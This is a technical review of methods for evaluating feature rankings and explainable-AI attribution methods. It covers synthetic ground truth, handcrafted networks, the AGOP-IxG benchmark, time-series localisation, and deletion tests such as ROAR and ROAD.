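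Casella and Consonni object that the proof relies on a coefficient that changes with the sample size so that it always stays below the threshold. They call such cases extreme, "even pathological", and show that a criterion can be both consistent and rate-optimal if we exclude them. If the coefficient exceeds the threshold by any fixed percentage, a large enough sample will almost always reveal it.

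The objection is convincing for most synthetic data, because a generator fixes the coefficients in advance and every true feature therefore exceeds the threshold given enough examples. *Model Selection Techniques* (2018) similarly distinguishes the minimax criterion, which lets the true model vary, from asymptotic efficiency, a weaker standard that keeps it fixed. According to *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012), a procedure that uses the data to choose between AIC and BIC can achieve asymptotic efficiency in both of the situations they were designed for. The objection is less convincing for real data. If thousands of genes have effects of gradually decreasing size, some will be close to the threshold at any sample size.

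The same conflict occurs outside regression. *Almost the Best of Three Worlds* (2014) extends the argument to a broad class of distributions called exponential families, and *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) proves it for choosing the number of components in a mixture. But Yang's theorem, like the lasso result, is about choosing a set of features, so it doesn't rule out a correct ranking that also leads to the best model if the cutoff is chosen to predict well.

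### When the two scores should agree

The mechanisms also show when a ground-truth score should predict model performance well. Suppose the target is the sum of four independent features and noise, each with a variance of one, and there are many irrelevant features. With plenty of data, a linear model trained on the four top-ranked features explains 80% of the target's variance if all four are relevant, 60% if three are, and so on, so precision in the top four determines its performance.

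This works because the features are about equally strong. If the coefficients are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 instead, a model built from a ranking that misses only the weakest feature still explains 83% of the variance, while one built from a ranking that misses only the strongest explains 21%. Both rankings have a precision of 0.75. A score would need to use the true weights, not just relevance labels, to tell them apart.

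Redundancy must also be low, because otherwise another feature in the list may substitute for a missing one. There should be many irrelevant features that a ranker could mistakenly rank highly. The downstream model must be able to use the signal in the relevant features, and noise must make it perform worse. Noise harms nearest neighbours when irrelevant features dominate the distances, and it harmed a plain neural network in the experiments by Cherepanova and colleagues. These conditions are consistent with ranking scores and model performance agreeing more closely in those experiments than in SelectArena, whose performance runs contained no added noise.

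*Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) reports a strong link between prediction and explanation in a related setting, using simulations that fitted Bayesian regression models to data with a known causal effect. When competing models shared correct causal assumptions, those that predicted new data better also estimated the effect with less error and led to better decisions about whether it existed. The trend usually held within individual datasets too. The shared assumptions matter because they prevent a model from gaining accuracy through a variable that distorts the estimated effect. A feature ranker usually works without such assumptions, so it can gain accuracy from copies and suppressors that may count as mistakes under the ground truth.

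## Does the same test work for explanations of a trained model?

A feature ranking describes a dataset, so it makes sense to check it against the program that generated the data. An attribution method describes a trained model by splitting its output for one example, such as a patient's predicted risk, among the inputs. If the model has not learned the rule in the program, the program is the wrong standard for judging the attribution.

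*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of ground truth. Data truth is the set of features that determine the target in the generating process, while model truth is the set that influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of X-ray images in which every picture of a tumour also contains a small cross. A model trained on them will learn to detect the cross. An attribution that highlights the cross is correct about the model, although a doctor would call it a bad explanation.

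### Why a faithful explanation can be marked wrong

The argument against marking attributions by data truth has three premises:

1. An attribution method should report which inputs the model uses.
2. Models that use different features can fit the same data equally well.
3. The data truth is the same for all of these models.

A faithful explanation of some of these models will therefore disagree with the ground truth. Suppose the program sets y = x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. A model that uses only x₂ predicts perfectly. Its faithful attribution is (0, 1), but the ground truth is (1, 0), so the attribution's R-squared is −3. A broken method that returned (1, 0) for every model would have an R-squared of 1.

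The second premise, known as the Rashomon effect, doesn't always hold. If the features are independent and all strongly relevant, a model that ignores one predicts worse, so a near-perfect model has to use them all. The argument is strongest when features are redundant, samples are small or the data contain shortcuts.

Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, trained convolutional networks to recognise shapes or dinosaurs pasted onto textured backgrounds. When every object appeared equally often on every background, three attribution methods placed 94% to 96% of the attribution on the object. When some objects appeared more often on certain backgrounds, the share fell to between 50% and 53%, because the networks had learned to use the background as a shortcut. Their average accuracy was higher in this case, at 93% rather than 86%, so accuracy did not reveal the shortcut. Scoring the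 attribution methods against the object's outline would penalise them for what the networks had learned.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, object even to using a linear model's own coefficients as the ground truth. A score that compares only order and sign would rate any explanation the same whether the coefficients were 0.7 and 0.3, 0.99 and 0.01, or 0.99 and 0.98, although these are very different models. This objection doesn't apply to R-squared between importance vectors, which would distinguish them. But the coefficients are also the same for every example, whereas an attribution for one patient should depend on that patient's values.

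### Fitting the answer to the model

One remedy is to build the model as well as the data. Lee and colleagues wrote the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network follows a known rule exactly, and trained ordinary networks on the same data for comparison. The table gives the mean squared error of two methods. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from a baseline, often zero, to the example. Shapley sampling estimates Shapley values.

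| Rule | Integrated Gradients, handcrafted | Integrated Gradients, trained | Shapley sampling, handcrafted | Shapley sampling, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
| One feature changes another's weight | 0.000 | 0.084 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| One feature cancels another | 0.175 | 0.060 | 0.055 | 0.068 |

On the second rule, Integrated Gradients is perfect for the handcrafted network but not for the trained one. The trained network had not learned the rule exactly, so at least part of this error probably comes from the network rather than from Integrated Gradients.

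Knowing the model also helps find faults in software. DeepLIFT, another attribution method, gave large scores to features that one handcrafted network ignores. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step that Captum, a popular library, applies in the wrong place. Correcting it cut the error from 62.9 to zero.

Handcrafted networks may not behave like trained ones, though. For the cancellation rule, Integrated Gradients did worse on the handcrafted network than on the trained one, because cancelling features push the handcrafted network's gradients to zero. Lee and colleagues suggest that a trained network spreads the cancellation over many neurons, so its gradients rarely reach zero.

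Another remedy is to keep the trained model and measure its behaviour. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues change one part of the input and define its true importance as the resulting change in the output:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j).

This works even for an inaccurate model. It also allows for spurious correlations, because gⱼ depends only on what the model does. To avoid unrealistic inputs, the image framework it builds on includes examples with missing parts in the training data.

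But changing one part at a time cannot detect substitutes. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1. When both are 1, switching off either leaves the output at 1, so each gets an importance of zero, even though the output depends only on these two inputs. Shapley values would give each an importance of one half.

The size of the change matters too. In the test on tabular data, three features take values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and the target is 1 if

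0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6.

The intervention lowers a feature by one step. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues then compute the overlap between true and estimated importance, where 1 is perfect. The plain gradient scored 0.98, while five other methods scored between 0.56 and 0.78. The gradient's high score is expected because the change over such a small step is almost exactly the gradient times 0.01.

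The other methods may be correctly measuring a different quantity. At x₁ = 1 the first sine curve is flat, so one step changes the sum by only 0.00006. At x₃ = 0.1, one step changes it by 0.0019, about 31 times as much. But compared with a baseline of zero, x₁ contributes 0.5 and x₃ only 0.02. A method with a zero baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, should therefore rank x₁ far above x₃, which would be wrong according to this ground truth.

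### AGOP-IxG in detail

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) uses data truth but tries to limit the resulting errors by scoring only the examples that the model classifies correctly, because a model may have used different features to reach a wrong answer.

Each of the three synthetic tasks has 5,000 samples, 20 features and three classes, with 1,000 samples held out for testing. Every class has a score, and the label is the class with the highest score after adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. In the linear task, five features determine the scores through random weights W, and the other 15 are irrelevant. The true attribution of feature j for class c has a closed form:

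aⱼ = |W_cj (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)| / Σₗ |W_cl (xₗ − x̄ₗ)|,

where x̄ⱼ is the feature's mean. With weights of 2, −1, 0.5, 1 and −1.5 and distances from the mean of 0.5, 2, −1, 0.1 and 0, the attributions are 0.28, 0.56, 0.14, 0.03 and 0. The second feature gets twice the share of the first with half the weight, because its value is so unusual in this example.

The other two tasks have nonlinear formulas, such as sin(x₀) + x₁² in the sparse task and x₀x₁ + x₂ in the interaction task. For these, Katakam replaces each feature's weight with its slope. He finds the slope by finite differences, moving the feature slightly in both directions and measuring how the true score changes.

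A network with four hidden layers learns each task, reaching 92%, 85% and 84% accuracy. Katakam compares five methods. Input × gradient multiplies each feature's value by the model's slope. AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method, measures values from their mean and first filters the slopes through a matrix built from the gradients of all the training examples, which suppresses directions that matter little on average. LIME fits a linear model to the network's outputs around the example, and SHAP approximates Shapley values. These are averages over four random seeds:

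| Method | Spearman, linear | Spearman, sparse | Spearman, interaction | Noise share, linear | Noise share, sparse | Noise share, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 | 0.066 | 0.244 | 0.402 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 | 0.160 | 0.409 | 0.496 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 | 0.245 | 0.453 | 0.526 |
| Input × gradient | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 | 0.299 | 0.461 | 0.536 |
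| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 | 0.172 | 0.619 | 0.629 |

The noise share is the fraction of the attribution given to features whose true attribution is zero. On a third measure, precision among the top features, LIME scored slightly higher than AGOP-IxG on the linear task (0.915 to 0.895), and SHAP and AGOP-IxG were nearly tied on the sparse task.

Ties in the ground truth lower these Spearman scores, as they do for feature rankings. In the linear task, a method that orders the five relevant features perfectly gets only 0.76 if its scores for the 15 irrelevant ones all differ. In the sparse task, each class score uses just two or three features. If the ground truth counts only the score of the class in question, as the linear formula does, the maximum is between 0.52 and 0.62. The best methods therefore score close to the maximum.

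A more serious problem is that the networks reached 100% accuracy on training labels that contain random noise. Katakam takes this to mean that the remaining test errors come from the label noise alone. But a network can fit random labels only by memorising them, and it may well use the irrelevant features to do this. Input × gradient uses the network's exact slopes, so its noise share of 30% on the linear task suggests that the network responds to those features. AGOP-IxG filters out much of this response, so its explanation is closer to the rule in the data but perhaps further from what the network does.

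Restricting the test to correct predictions doesn't solve this, because a network can predict the correct class from the wrong features. The formula also may not match what a network uses even when the network has learned the task perfectly. A feature that raises all three class scores equally can't affect which one is highest, so the network doesn't need to use it, but Katakam's formula still gives it credit. One test in *XAI-Units* penalises methods for crediting this kind of feature.

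### Localisation in time series and images

For time series and images, researchers usually check whether the attribution falls on the relevant part of the input. The *xaitimesynth* software (Baer, 2026) adds a pattern, such as a pulse or a wave, to a background signal and records its location. One of its scores is the share of the attribution that falls within the pattern's time window. Another is the area under the precision-recall curve, which treats each time step as a feature to label as relevant or irrelevant.

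Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) used this design in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, with series of 150 steps, two kinds of neural network and three attribution methods. They rescaled the area under the precision-recall curve so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. Average scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.75. Some of the lowest were for level shifts, where the attributions may focus on the edges of the window instead of covering all of it.

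Baer warns that the generator may leave unintended differences between classes. Standardising each series separately could create such a difference. Suppose a level shift has a height of 1 in one class and 2 in the other and lasts 60 of the 150 steps. Standardising shrinks the background noise to a standard deviation of about 0.90 in the first class and 0.71 in the second. A network could then distinguish the classes by the background alone, in which case a faithful attribution would fall outside the window.

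Domeniconi and colleagues place six kinds of geometric shape on crowded scenes from *Where's Waldo?*. They use the same distribution of backgrounds for every class to keep networks from using the background as a shortcut. The networks reach about 99% accuracy, so they must be using the shapes, though not necessarily every pixel of them.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues instead remove parts such as wings and tails from bird silhouettes. The best overlap with the true importance was only 0.38. LIME had the lowest overlap, 0.29, but the highest AUC, 0.93. It separated the bird from the background well without finding which parts mattered. When they turned the outlines into time series, RISE, which masks random stretches of the series, had the best overlap, 0.52.

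### Deleting inputs, with and without retraining

On real data, where no ground truth exists, researchers often delete the inputs that an attribution method ranks highest and measure how much the model's output or accuracy changes. Deleting a value means replacing it with zero, an average or noise. The test takes little compute because the model isn't retrained, but it gives the model inputs unlike any it was trained on.

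Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in real data and a model computes 11x₁ − 10x₂. On that data, its output equals x₁. If both features are 1, the output is 1. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output to 11, but this combination of values never occurs in the data. Rawal and colleagues argue that an explanation of the model's behaviour on real data should not depend on such cases.

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2019) proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain") to avoid this distribution shift. ROAR removes the top-ranked inputs from both the training and test data, trains a new model and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy means a better ranking. Hooker and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a deliberately bad ranking that put the uninformative features first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the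 ranking were good, but with retraining it didn't fall until 75% of the features were gone and only informative ones remained.

If ROAR removes the same columns from every example, its curve is the same as the reverse feature addition curve, because removing the top features leaves the lower-ranked ones. Keeping the top features and retraining gives an ordinary validation curve.

Retraining fixes the distribution shift but changes what the test measures. In the example above, a new model trained without x₂ performs just as well, because x₁ carries the same information. ROAR therefore makes x₂ look useless, even though it looked extremely important in the first test. ROAR measures how much information about the target remains in the data, whereas an attribution is supposed to describe the original model.

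On several large image datasets, Hooker and colleagues found that many popular attribution methods did no better under ROAR than random rankings. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this result to the test itself. Attributions differ from image to image, so ROAR deletes different pixels in each, and these deletions can create new clues about the class.

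If 60 of 100 dog pictures and 40 of 100 cat pictures show a leash, guessing from the leash alone is right 60% of the time. The leash counts as evidence for "dog" and against "cat", so ROAR removes it from the dog pictures, where its attribution is positive, and leaves it in the cat pictures. Every picture with a leash then shows a cat, and guessing from the leash alone is right 70% of the time. The retrained model improves because the attribution was right. Averaging attributions into one ranking and removing the same columns from every row avoids this problem.

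Cai and colleagues recommend keeping the top-ranked inputs instead of removing them, and retraining only the model's last layer, which makes the test about 100 times faster. On three small image datasets, ROAR rated all three of their attribution methods worse than random. The versions that keep the top inputs consistently ranked Integrated Gradients first, as Cai and colleagues expected from theory. This is weak evidence for the new test, because nobody knows the correct ranking of the methods. On a larger network, Swin-T, Integrated Gradients did about as badly as a random ranking.

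Rawal and colleagues propose measuring how well the top-ranked features predict the model's own output on real data, much like a validation curve with the model's predictions as the target. This test needs neither unrealistic inputs nor a known answer. But an attribution that named a feature the model ignores would still get a perfect score if that feature were a copy of one the model uses.

### Do ground-truth scores agree with deletion tests?

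Katakam's benchmark includes both kinds of test, although on different data. The real-data part applies ROAR to two public datasets, Adult (predicting income) and Credit (predicting default on a credit card), removing between 5% and 50% of the features. The measure is the area under the accuracy curve, where lower is better:

| Method | Adult | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
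| Input × gradient | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

AGOP-IxG, the best method on the synthetic tasks by Spearman correlation, came last on Adult and third on Credit. The rank correlation between the methods' average Spearman scores on the synthetic tasks and their results was −0.6 for Adult and −0.1 for Credit. Neither is statistically significant, because with five methods only a perfect match or a perfect reversal would be.

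Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features on real data. The results would look much the same if the test couldn't distinguish good rankings from bad ones, and the comparison includes no random ranking to rule this out. The Credit dataset is a particularly poor test because always predicting "no default" would be correct for about 78% of clients, slightly more than the 77.4% the network reached using every feature.

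Baer and colleagues compared a deletion score with the ground-truth score on the same examples. Their deletion test replaces time steps one by one with zero or noise, without retraining the model. It does this twice, once starting from the most important step and once from the least important. The deletion score is the average difference in the model's confidence between the two orders. Its Spearman correlation with the ground-truth score ranged from −0.18 to 0.29 across eight datasets and two classes.

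The scores often differed on which class had the better attributions. The ground-truth score favoured the class with the stronger or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, and the deletion score favoured the other class in six. This may be because a network with two classes can predict one by default. Deleting the default class's pattern then hardly lowers the network's confidence in that class, even if the attribution found the pattern perfectly.

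These correlations compare examples, but someone choosing an attribution method needs to know whether the same method does best on both scores. The averages Baer and colleagues report for zero replacement suggest that it often doesn't. One of the three methods has the best average on both scores in fewer than half of the 32 combinations of network, dataset and class, compared with about a third expected by chance.

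Domeniconi and colleagues got a more favourable result for ROAD, a deletion test that blends the deleted pixels into their surroundings to reduce the distribution shift. They ran ten attribution methods on four networks and correlated several scores that need no ground truth with each attribution's similarity to the true shape. ROAD tracked that similarity more closely than Average Drop, a widely used score that measures how much confidence the model loses when it is given only the highlighted regions. A map that gives almost every pixel the same value can score well on Average Drop but not on ROAD.

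The paper's own score, ARCC, had the highest correlation. It combines ROAD with a measure of the map's stability and a penalty for highlighting too much of the image. The true maps in this dataset are often small, so the penalty may account for part of its lead. On a second dataset, of synthetic birds, ARCC and ROAD did about equally well and Average Drop was again the worst. But the reference score for the birds depends partly on removing body parts and measuring the change in the output, which gives deletion tests such as ROAD an advantage.
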